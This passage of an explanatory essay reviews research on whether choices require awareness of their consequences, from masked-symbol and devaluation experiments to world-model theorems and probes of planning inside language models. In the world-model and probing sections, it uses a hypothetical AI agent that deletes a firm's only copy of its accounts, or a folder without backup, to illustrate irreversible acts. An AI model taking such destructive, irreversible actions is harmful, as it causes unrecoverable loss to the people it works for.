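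Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, found no evidence that people can use masked (hidden) symbols, even after learning what the symbols mean. They tested 38 volunteers, 25 of whom remained in the main analysis, and scored how well people's responses separated winning from losing symbols, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The average score was 2.90 with the symbols in plain view and 0.03 with masked symbols. When the researchers then masked the symbols that people had just learned in plain view, the score was −0.26, also no better than chance. The results are evidence against a moderate or large effect of masked symbols, but an effect below about 0.3 on this scale could have gone undetected.

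These failures do not show that people must be conscious of *consequences*. The participants saw every win and loss, so they knew what was at stake. But they could not tell which situation they were in, which would lead to poor choices whatever role consciousness plays in choosing. Masking also weakens the brain's response to a symbol, in addition to removing awareness of it. As with blindsight, either effect could explain the failure.

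Alamia, Orban de Xivry and colleagues (2016), in *Unconscious associative learning with conscious cues*, avoided this problem by leaving the cues visible. Certain colours went with certain directions of motion, and people learned the link without being aware of it. But they learned what would appear on a screen rather than the consequences of their own actions.

### Outcomes that lose their value

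Other experiments test directly whether an expected outcome guides an action. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then made the rats ill with injections, so that some came to dislike the lever pellets and others the free ones. When they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, the rats that disliked the lever pellets pressed less than the others.

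The lever had to deliver no pellets in this last stage. If it had delivered the nasty pellets, any animal would gradually have learned to stop pressing by trial and error. Without them, a rat could hold back only if it remembered which food the lever used to bring and took into account that it no longer wanted that food. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. Adams found a year later that rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The sight of the lever now triggered the movement, whatever the pellet was worth, which psychologists call a habit. The clerk who clears the largest folder every Friday may be acting from habit in this sense. Machine-learning researchers draw a similar distinction between systems that predict outcomes and systems that store only values.

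The rats' behaviour is good evidence that they represented the outcome, but it does not show whether that representation was conscious. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later found that rats sometimes kept working for a food that had made them ill until they had tasted it again. The researchers suggested that an animal must experience its new reaction to a food before its goals change. If so, feeling may help set the value of outcomes. But the experiment shows only that the rats needed to taste the food again, and a system that registered the taste without feeling anything might update its goals in the same way.

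Habits are hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce them, although long training reliably does so in rats. Newer tests put people under time pressure and both raise and lower the value of outcomes. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) describes an experiment that combined such a test with masked symbols.

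Participants learned over 400 trials to "take" or "pass" each of four symbols. Each symbol hid one of two brands of ice cream. In the training block for one pair of symbols, one brand earned a point and the other lost one. For the other pair, these values were reversed. In the test, the experimenters announced that the same brand was now worth collecting for all four symbols. This left the correct response to two symbols unchanged and reversed it for the other two. Participants had 600 milliseconds to respond. The analysis included 75 of the 100 people tested.

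| Ice cream behind the symbol | Trained response | Correct response now | Correct when visible | Correct when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valuable | take | take | 86% | 46% |
| Newly valuable | pass | take | 54% | 44% |
| Still worthless | pass | pass | 86% | 56% |
| Newly worthless | take | pass | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people did much worse when the right response had changed, even though they had just heard which brand to collect, because their practised response interfered. With masked symbols, this difference disappeared. People just passed a little more often than they took, so the masked symbols triggered neither the habit nor a considered response.

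This experiment suggests that even habits, which many people think of as running without awareness, need a visible cue, though they can run without attention to the outcome. The clerk sees the folder, but its contents don't affect what he does.

It is less certain how far the mistakes in the visible test were true habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experiment fails to make an outcome properly worthless, researchers may mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, a person who still partly wants the ice cream has a reason to take it. A person who couldn't recall in time which brand went with a symbol would also seem to act from habit, and Höhmann and colleagues' quiz after training asked only for the correct response to each symbol, not for the brand.

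### Knowing the consequences and choosing badly anyway

The gap between knowledge and choice is far wider in some patients. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had done well in his profession until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain when he was 35. His intelligence afterwards was well above average, but he could take hours to decide where to eat. He went bankrupt after putting his savings into a business venture that others had warned him against, lost one job after another, and divorced twice.

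Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave EVR a series of social problems to talk through. They asked him to think of possible responses, plan the steps to a goal and predict what would happen in situations such as a bank clerk handing someone too much money. He did as well as healthy people. Damasio reports that after listing a good set of options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

The Iowa card game showed the same split between knowing the consequences and choosing well. Three of the six patients in the 1997 study worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, and none of the six began to sweat before a risky draw. Bechara and colleagues count this as further support for their hypothesis, but say the main evidence comes from other studies of patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. In their view, these patients know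 the consequences but lack the emotional signal that would make this knowledge affect their choices.

Other explanations fit the card game results at least as well. Because the bad decks pay more at first, a player has to give up an early preference, and some patients with this damage find it hard to reverse anything they have learned. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues reply that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to reverse a preference, so their hypothesis predicts this difficulty. They also cite a mathematical model by Julie Stout, which suggests that the patients follow the most recent outcome and neglect earlier ones. The patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner than healthy players. *Emotion,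 Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on feedback from the body.

Whichever explanation is right, being able to state consequences was not enough for EVR to choose well. He would probably have done well on the understanding and reasoning questions in a clinical interview, which also deal with a described situation. But he is only one case, and the tests he passed were conversations about imaginary people, without the time pressure, temptation and open-endedness of his own life.

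### Thinking of consequences without being asked

Saver and Damasio asked EVR what would happen, but in ordinary life people are rarely asked. In the 1960s, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz tried to measure how readily people think of consequences without a prompt. He gave male students short stories about someone facing a decision that would affect others, and asked them to describe what was going through the person's mind. The more often a student mentioned effects on other people's welfare, the higher Schwartz scored him on "awareness of consequences". Schwartz also asked the students which moral norms they accepted, and asked the men they lived with to rate how considerate and helpful the students were.

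Housemates judged that students who accepted the norms more strongly also behaved better, but only among students with high scores. Among those with low scores, accepting the norms was hardly related to behaviour. Schwartz concluded that people act on a norm such as helping others only when they notice that somebody's welfare depends on what they do.

This supports the idea that awareness of consequences matters to choice, but the evidence is correlational. Students who care more about others may both think about them more and treat them better. Researchers also disagree about how awareness, responsibility and norms are related. Judith de Groot and Linda Steg argued in 2009, from several surveys, that awareness of consequences makes people feel responsible, which then makes them feel obligated. Schwartz's early results had suggested instead that awareness activates norms people already hold.

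### Decisions that matter

Benjamin Libet's participants moved a hand whenever they felt like it, and the timing had no consequences. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the readiness potential, the electrical build-up Libet had recorded, also comes before choices with consequences. About 20 people saw pairs of charities and pressed a left or right key to choose one. In some blocks, the chosen charity stood to receive $1,000, while in others both would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The experimenters paid out one of the decisions.

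The familiar build-up of brain activity preceded the key presses that made no difference, but it was largely absent before the choices that decided where the money went, even though the hand movements were the same. A possible explanation, based on a computer model, is that random fluctuations in brain activity may determine which key someone presses when she has no reason to prefer either. Averaging over many trials makes these fluctuations look like a gradual build-up. When she does have a reason, her choice depends mostly on her preference for one charity.

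Libet's readiness potential is therefore not evidence that the brain settles important choices before people are aware of making them. But its absence does not show that conscious thought settles them either, because Maoz and colleagues varied what depended on the choice but not whether people were conscious of it. An unconscious comparison of the two charities might also produce no readiness potential.

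### People who defend a choice they did not make

Researchers who rely on questions assume that people can report what guided their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden cast doubt on this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other picture. Most people did not object, and many gave reasons that could not have guided their choice. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

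Later studies found that the size of the effect, which Johansson and Hall call choice blindness, depends on when and how the experimenter asks. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested 32 people in Singapore on a computer. They pointed out the swap at once on 17 per cent of trials, close to the 13 per cent in the Swedish study. But by the end 12 of them had pointed out at least one swap, and another 12 mentioned the swapping when asked whether they had noticed any problems, so three-quarters had noticed something. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10 per cent of the swaps at once, but more than half when asked later.

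Pupil measurements suggest the same. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses them to argue that many participants notice the swap but do not report it, and that others accept the wrong picture because they remember their choice only faintly. Some who notice may be too polite to accuse an experimenter of a mistake.

Choice blindness shows that the explanations people give after a choice can be unreliable. It does not show that people choose without knowing what they are choosing, since participants could see both faces when they pointed and the choice had no consequences to foresee. Someone who sincerely cites earrings that the face he chose didn't have is working out a plausible reason from the picture in front of him, and he might do the same when explaining a choice he really made. Clinicians hearing a patient's reasons and juries hearing a defendant's face the same difficulty, though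 people probably remember a decision about an amputation better than a preference between two strangers.

### What counts as being aware

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that a test of awareness should give consistent results, measure the knowledge that drives the choice, come as soon as possible after the choice, and be sensitive enough to detect everything the person knows. By these standards, the open questions in the first Iowa study were not sensitive enough. Pessiglione's final block came late, and most people's chances to report a swapped photograph also come late. When researchers have corrected such faults, they have usually found more awareness.

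Whether a choice counts as unconscious depends partly on how awareness is defined. In the Iowa study, a player with only a hunch about the decks counted as not yet knowing the strategy, but in Skora's experiments, a correct answer based on a hunch counted as conscious. The same choice could therefore be classed differently in the two studies. A player who feels that deck B is dangerous, even if she cannot give a reason, has some idea of what choosing it might lead to, and a modest version of the epistemic condition requires only that.

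Some choices need little awareness of outcomes. When nothing depends on which key a person presses, she needs to know only that it doesn't matter. People can also make practised responses without attending to the outcome, as long as they see the cue, but these responses go wrong when the outcome changes. The case for awareness is strongest for choices that must take account of new information about consequences. Adams and Dickinson's experiments with rats show that these choices need a representation of the outcome. No well-controlled experiment described here has found people making such choices without some awareness of the situation, which is roughly what Levy's thesis about the workspace would predict.

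King and Carruthers could still reply that masking removes too much. Settling this would require two conditions in which people identify a symbol equally well but differ in how aware they are of it. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham came close in 2006. By changing the time between a shape and its mask, they found two settings at which people named the shape with the same accuracy but reported seeing it far more often at one setting. None of the studies above combined that method with a change in what the symbols led to. If people adapted to the new consequences equally well at both settings, their choices would depend on the information rather than on awareness of it. If they adapted only when they said they had seen the symbol, the consciousness condition would have its first strong experimental support.

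## Mathematical results on whether capable agents must predict outcomes

Whether a computer program represents the outcomes of its actions, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did, depends on how it chooses those actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, a number its designers want it to maximise. It can learn this with or without predicting the actions' outcomes. But researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who watches a program succeed at enough different goals can work out the outcomes of its actions from its choices.

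### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Suppose a robot in a small maze can turn left into room A or right into room B. A door in room A leads to a box worth 10 points, and a door in room B leads to a box worth 6.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each place and takes the action with the highest value. After enough practice, it has 10 for left and 6 for right. These numbers summarize the rewards that followed each turn, but they don't represent the rooms or boxes. A model-based learner stores where each action leads and what each box holds. It chooses by following each route through its model and adding up the rewards, which also gives 10 and 6. The two robots behave the same way as long as the maze doesn't change.

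Now someone empties the first box and sends the robot a message about it. The model-based robot replaces the 10 with 0, calculates that left is now worth 0, and turns right. The model-free robot cannot store this information, so it has to walk the route again. Suppose it moves each stored value halfway towards what it finds next, either the points in a box or the stored value of the door in the room it has just entered. On the first trip, the door in room A is still worth 10, so left stays at 10, and then the empty box lowers the door to 5. The second trip lowers left to 7.5 and the door to 2.5. The third lowers left to 5, which is less than 6, so the robot turns right on its fourth trip.

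In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed a method between these two, the successor representation. For each action, the robot stores how often it expects to reach each place afterwards, and it stores the worth of each place separately. Turning left leads to the first box once and never to the second, so its value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. When the robot receives the message that the first box is empty, this value drops to 0 at once. But if builders swap the passages behind the doors, so that room A leads to the second box, the stored expectations are out of date until the robot has walked the routes again.

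| Method | Left and right at first | Just after news that the first box is empty | Just after news that the passages have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Model-based | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 6 and 10 |

### Which of these systems act for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) that reinforcement-learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks we may reasonably say that those that use a model to search forward through possible futures also act for reasons. The model-based robot turns right because it predicts that this will lead to six points, which is close to Davidson's combination of a desire and a belief. The model-free robot's value of 6 reflects only that turning right has gone well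 before. It can't drop that reason when it is told that the points are gone, even if past success is a perfectly good reason to turn right, as a critic could argue.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) hold instead that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. A thermostat fails this test, and the brain pathways behind blindsight may fail it too. All three maze robots seem to pass while they are learning, but a chess program that looks ten moves ahead by fixed rules seems to fail. The condition therefore tests for adaptability rather than foresight, and Kagan and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient for agency.

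Adlam and colleagues hold that agency itself requires foresight, and they support this with two theorems by Jonathan Richens and others at Google DeepMind. Both theorems concern world models, a term people use loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict how a situation will develop. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which spots it has cleaned has a model of the present, but it may be unable to predict what its next move will do.

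The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models, because a machine can keep checking the world directly. Model-free systems that handle many tasks seem to support his view, but "model-free" describes how developers train a system, and a large network trained this way might still learn to predict outcomes. The good regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but it shows very little, because a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it.

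### Coping with a changed world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that still decide well after their surroundings change. It describes the surroundings as a causal model, which consists of the relevant variables, arrows from direct causes to their effects, and the probability of each effect given those causes. A change alters one or more variables by a fixed rule, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value, and may apply only some of the time. The agent learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise.

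Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to work out what the treatment does to their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every change of this kind, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct the whole causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's expected utility is slightly below the best possible, the observer gets an approximate model. The errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

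The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an inspector accepts or rejects machine parts without seeing them and scores a point for each correct verdict. She never says how many parts are normally faulty. An observer tells her that a certain share of the parts has been replaced with faulty ones, and raises that share until she starts rejecting. If she switches when the share passes 28.6 per cent, half of all parts must be faulty at that point. Faulty parts among the other 71.4 per cent must make up the remaining 21.4 percentage points, so 30 per cent of ordinary parts are faulty. By combining changes to several variables, the observer can also find out which variables affect which others.

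The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the surroundings, and it excludes a few finely balanced cases. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the surroundings on which the utility depends. This second assumption holds when an inspector judges a part, because the verdict doesn't alter the part, but it fails when an agent runs a delete command on a server. The 2024 result is therefore about knowing how the world works, and only indirectly about foreseeing the consequences of one's own acts. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this assumption, and according to its title, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) does so.

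### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The second theorem deals with actions that do change the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state, the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay constant over time. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

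Each goal the agent receives is either a sequence of steps, such as "reach the door and push it, then be on the other side", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

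Suppose a sticking door opens on 35 per cent of pushes, and we want to learn this rate from the robot's behaviour alone. We give the robot a goal that requires it to press either a green or a red button and then push the door 20 times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. We then check which button it chooses at different values of k.

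| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | red |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | red |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | green |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | green |

A perfect agent switches to green at 7. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by the 20 tries, which gives 0.325, close to the true 0.35. An agent with δ = 0.3 might switch at 6, because 0.42 is more than 70 per cent of 0.58. The estimate would then be 0.275.

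Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability p and a goal depth d, the procedure can always find an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Twenty pushes make a goal of depth 41, because each push involves two steps and the button adds one. With a perfect agent, the error for the sticking door is then at most √(0.455 / 40), or about 0.11. With 2,000 pushes it is at most about 0.01. Deeper goals can compensate for any failure rate below 100%, although keeping the failure rate down gets harder for an agent as goals get deeper. An observer who repeats the procedure for every state, action and result can reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

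Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agents were model-based, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model. It did not test whether a model-free system would develop one.

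### Weaker assumptions

Real systems often choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, but the estimates get worse. For the same door and 20 pushes, an agent with δ = 0.2 that sometimes chooses at random could lead the observer to an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. Cifuentes also has to assume that δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between red and green always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternative sequences.

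*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well on average over the either-or goals, instead of on every goal. This is more realistic, but part of the upper bound on the error does not shrink as the number of tries grows. If an agent falls 5 per cent short on average, the upper bound on its average error stays above 0.05 even after a million tries.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can have a perfect model of this kind without being able to say what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the robot knows that the door opens on 35 per cent of pushes and 35 per cent of pulls. If a push has just failed, the robot can't tell from these rates whether a pull would have worked at that moment. People make such judgments when they regret a choice or blame someone for one, and these theorems don't guarantee that a capable agent can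 make them.

### Agents and consequences the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. To reach a goal that the next step settles, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices between such goals put no limit on what the probabilities could be. Such an agent may still know something about consequences, since a ranking of actions by their likely results is knowledge of a sort, but it could equally be following a list of habits. The theorem also does not apply to a robot trained for a single purpose, like the model-free robot in the maze, because it covers only agents that succeed at many different goals.

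The theorem also does not cover irreversible acts, which is a more serious gap. It assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state, and the procedure has the agent repeat the same action many times. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a firm's accounts from a server cannot restore them, so the real server does not satisfy the assumption. Developers could instead test the agent on copies of the server that they restore after each trial. But the evidence of what the agent knew would then come from its success on the copies, and someone would still have to check that it treats the real server the same way.

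Rare consequences can also go unnoticed. If pushing the door breaks it once in a thousand times, the error bound for a perfect agent and 20 tries is about 0.007, seven times the true probability. An agent that thought the door could never break would make the same choices between the either-or goals as one that knew the risk. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of distinctions that make no difference to its tasks. If the lack of a backup never mattered in any of an AI agent's tasks, even an excellent record doesn't imply that it takes backups into account.

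Some writers cite the result without these conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents it as proof that general-purpose agents must have world models, and then trains a separate model to predict how software environments respond to commands. The theorem supports the claim that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, it has learned how its environment works, but it does not establish whether any AI agent now in use is that good.

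### Having the information and using it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices, taken together, contain the information in a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses a model to plan. They acknowledge that their agents could be like a taxi driver who has memorised the first turning to take for every possible trip in a city. Anyone who asked him about enough trips could draw a map from his answers, although he never pictures one. Adlam and colleagues' point about look-up tables makes pure memorisation unlikely in a complicated environment, but there are many possibilities between a complete table and a model that the agent consults before each choice.

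The theorem therefore supports Adlam and colleagues' view of agency less than it first seems to, because they require an agent to compare predicted consequences, not merely to contain the information. Kagan and colleagues similarly warn that systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside. Researchers need an intervention, such as the language swap in Claude, to find out whether a prediction guides a particular choice.

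Even so, the result goes further than Savage's, because the probabilities in his proof may be unrelated to the facts. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit probabilities and utilities even to a program that picks its actions at random. Their procedure recovers the real probabilities because they assume that the agent actually succeeds. If one assumes instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers the probabilities it believes, including its mistakes. The cook who follows the card about the sixth egg satisfies Savage's axioms, but he would fail if someone gave him a different goal.

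None of these proofs uses the concept of consciousness. Their assumptions concern states, actions and rates of success, which a philosophical zombie could satisfy as well as a person. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what an agent knows. Nayebi finds that agents facing a mixture of conditions need lasting internal variables that track which condition they are in. He compares these variables to functional building blocks of emotion, but the comparison is to what emotions do and gives no reason to think that the agent feels anything.

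One of Cifuentes's cases shows how far such a model can be from awareness of consequences. His theorem applies even to an agent to which every state looks the same. Its best strategy is to press the right button and then move at random, since it will eventually push the door 20 times without noticing. Only the first move requires knowledge, since the agent must act on the right probability, however it got it. Its choice of button therefore reveals how often the door opens, although the agent never finds out whether it has opened. Cifuentes finds this odd and suggests defining goals by what the agent can observe. But then a completely blind agent needs no knowledge of its surroundings to do as well as possible, and the theorem no longer holds.

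## Experiments that look for foreseen outcomes inside language models

The theorems about capable agents do not establish whether a predicted outcome guides any particular choice, because a world model can be implicit in an agent's choices even if the agent never uses it. With language models, researchers can look for the prediction directly. They can record every number the network computes and change part of its internal state to see whether its answer changes.

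### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the AI agent has information, before it issues the delete command, that the folder has no backup. We write 2,000 descriptions of folders, half of them with a backup, and record the network's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, at the last token before each answer. A probe is a small program that learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is positive when there is a backup and negative when there isn't. If the state were only (0.8, −0.3) and the weights were 2 and 1, the sum would be 1.3 and the probe would classify the folder as having a backup. We then test the probe on descriptions it hasn't seen. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, the state contains information about backups.

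Even when a probe can predict an outcome from a network's internal state, the network may not have worked it out. The state depends on the prompt, so a powerful probe can sometimes use information about the prompt to work out the outcome itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 testing how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Information that the network did compute may also have no effect on its answer. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can accurately read properties a network doesn't need for its task.

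To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines presence and use separately for models that write rhyming couplets, which might follow a line ending in "fright" with one ending in "night". A place in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than at other places. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the state there with one from a run heading for a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme. The equivalent test for the AI agent would be to replace its "no backup" state with a "backup" state and check whether it still issues the same command.

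### The path not taken

When a model picks option A, its answer doesn't show whether it also represented option B. It might have compared the two or followed a rule of thumb based only on A. In the preprint *Before the Choice* (November 2026), Sion looked for information about the rejected option. The idea came from a 2007 study in which Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded rats' brain activity at a difficult junction in a maze. The activity represented positions that moved ahead of the rat, sometimes down one path and then down the other.

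Sion separates three things that such an experiment might find: content, which is information about possible later states; processing, which is constructing or updating that information; and guidance, which is the effect of that information on the choice. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For example, the maze robot that stores how often each turn leads to each place has content, but it doesn't search ahead when it chooses.

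Each maze was a written description of two actions, A and B, with rules for which state led to which and the reward at the end of each path. The model had to answer with one letter. Suppose A leads through the states dax, mip and tor to a reward of 9, while B leads through wug, fep and zil to a reward of 4. The model should answer A, and the probe should identify "fep", the second state on the rejected path, from among the six labels. In an earlier version of the task, the target was the last state on the rejected path. Sion dropped that version after noticing that in all 300 trial mazes this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

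This test requires a model that can solve the mazes. On two-step mazes, where guessing would give 50 per cent, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, Qwen3-32B 61 per cent and OLMo-3.1-32B 55 per cent. Sion used Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, because it got 60 out of 60 two-step mazes and 48 out of 60 four-step mazes right.

Each maze in the main test had a twin with the same best action but a different rejected path. The probe scored only if it found the right state in both mazes, which random guessing would do in one of 36 pairs (0.028). Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance, then ran the test once on mazes kept sealed until then. To pass, the probe had to beat four simpler methods, one of which used only seven features of the text and the model's answer and traced no paths.

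The probe got about 6 of 293 pairs right (0.020) and the simple text method got about 57 right (0.195), so the preregistered prediction failed.

### Why the failure does not show that foresight is absent

Sion then checked whether the probe could have succeeded. The probe could not reliably find even the first state on the chosen path, which was printed in the prompt. Simpler probes identified the model's upcoming action almost perfectly and estimated the gap between the two rewards with a score of about 0.93. The main probe was weak because it compared the model's internal state with fixed representations of the labels, taken out of context.

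Representations taken as the model processed each label in the maze worked much better, but a probe could seem to decode the rejected path when it had decoded only the chosen one. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each path, so finding one identified the other. A program that found the chosen state and named the other scored 0.818 on pairs, while the new probe scored 0.688.

Sion therefore redesigned the mazes. The rejected path now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the twin maze, the reward and the dead end switched branches, but the labels and the chosen path stayed the same. The rules that differed came after the labels in the prompt, so the model's representations of the labels were identical in both mazes. A decoder that relied only on those representations and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both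 mazes, and would be right about only one. Any accuracy above 50 per cent would have to come from the model's state just before it answered.

The correct answers in the twin mazes are always opposite, so a decoder that always switches its answer between them gets both right half the time, even if it can't tell which branch is which. It is easy to mistake the chance level for a quarter, which is the rate for independent guesses. Sion therefore scored each maze separately.

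In the first run the probe failed a preset check, so its result meant little. After training on more mazes, it passed.

| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen path, out of twelve labels | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Which branch continues on the chosen path | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Which branch continues on the rejected path, label representations identical | 0.521 | 0.5 |
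| The same, label representations free to differ | 0.703 | 0.5 |

The result for the rejected path, 0.521, has a p-value of 0.18, so a probe with no information would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time. Sion concludes that this probe did not detect the rejected continuation, but declines to conclude that Gemma had no foresight. The study covers one model, one kind of probe and one family of puzzles, and the true effect could be small. Sion did not run a final test with 600 new sets of mazes because it would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the observed 0.02.

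The last row of the table is some evidence that the model processed the rejected path. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and a model could get the same information by tracing backwards from the rewards, without simulating a journey down the path.

The readable difference between the rewards may matter more for choice than the missing route. To choose between two options, someone needs to know where each leads, but not every step along the way. Gemma may have represented how much better one option was than the other without keeping the details of the worse one. That would satisfy the modest epistemic condition if it guided the answer. Sion did not test whether it did, because none of the experiments changed the model's internal state.

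### Correct answers that a model does not give

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small networks, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, to find a path between two points in a graph. The prompt lists which points are connected, in random order. Each puzzle has two correct paths, say 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy that shares no intermediate points with either. The network writes out one correct path, and the researchers tested whether its state beforehand also contains information about the other correct path.

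The team measured this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two separate coin tosses share none, while a tossed coin and its mirror image share one bit. The team compressed the network's states and the paths into short codes to make the calculation feasible. In networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, the states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy when the paths had four points, and 1.45 times as much when they had six. The networks found a correct path 92 per cent of the time on the short puzzles and 60 per cent on the long ones.

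This does not contradict Sion's result, because the unused path here is an equally good answer, while Gemma's rejected path was the worse option. A network that marks every point connected to the goal would keep traces of both correct paths without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report associations between states and paths, but they did not test whether removing the trace of the unused path changed the answer, so its effect is unknown.

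They also found that how far ahead a network looks depends on its task. When it produced sentences from an artificial grammar, its initial state was much less strongly associated with later words, and the association had dropped to about a fifth by the tenth word after the first. On the short path puzzles, the initial state carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, perhaps because the network was working backwards from the goal. An AI agent trained mostly on tasks where only the next step matters might similarly carry little information about later consequences.

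Networks seem limited in how much they can plan without writing anything down. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes small networks that learned to plan three steps ahead on most puzzles but lost nearly all of this skill when the puzzles had more steps or branches. Making the networks larger did not help. Many of their errors were on the correct branch, so they had often started in the right direction but failed to complete the route.

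### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are convenient for testing plans because a poet has to prepare the last word of a line while writing the earlier ones. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, build on a case study of Anthropic's Haiku model by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. They say that a model plans successfully if its internal state helps cause the final word and the words leading up to that word make it more likely. They tested 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. At the end of the first line, they added a pattern pointing to a different rhyme to the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and affected the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models plan to some extent.

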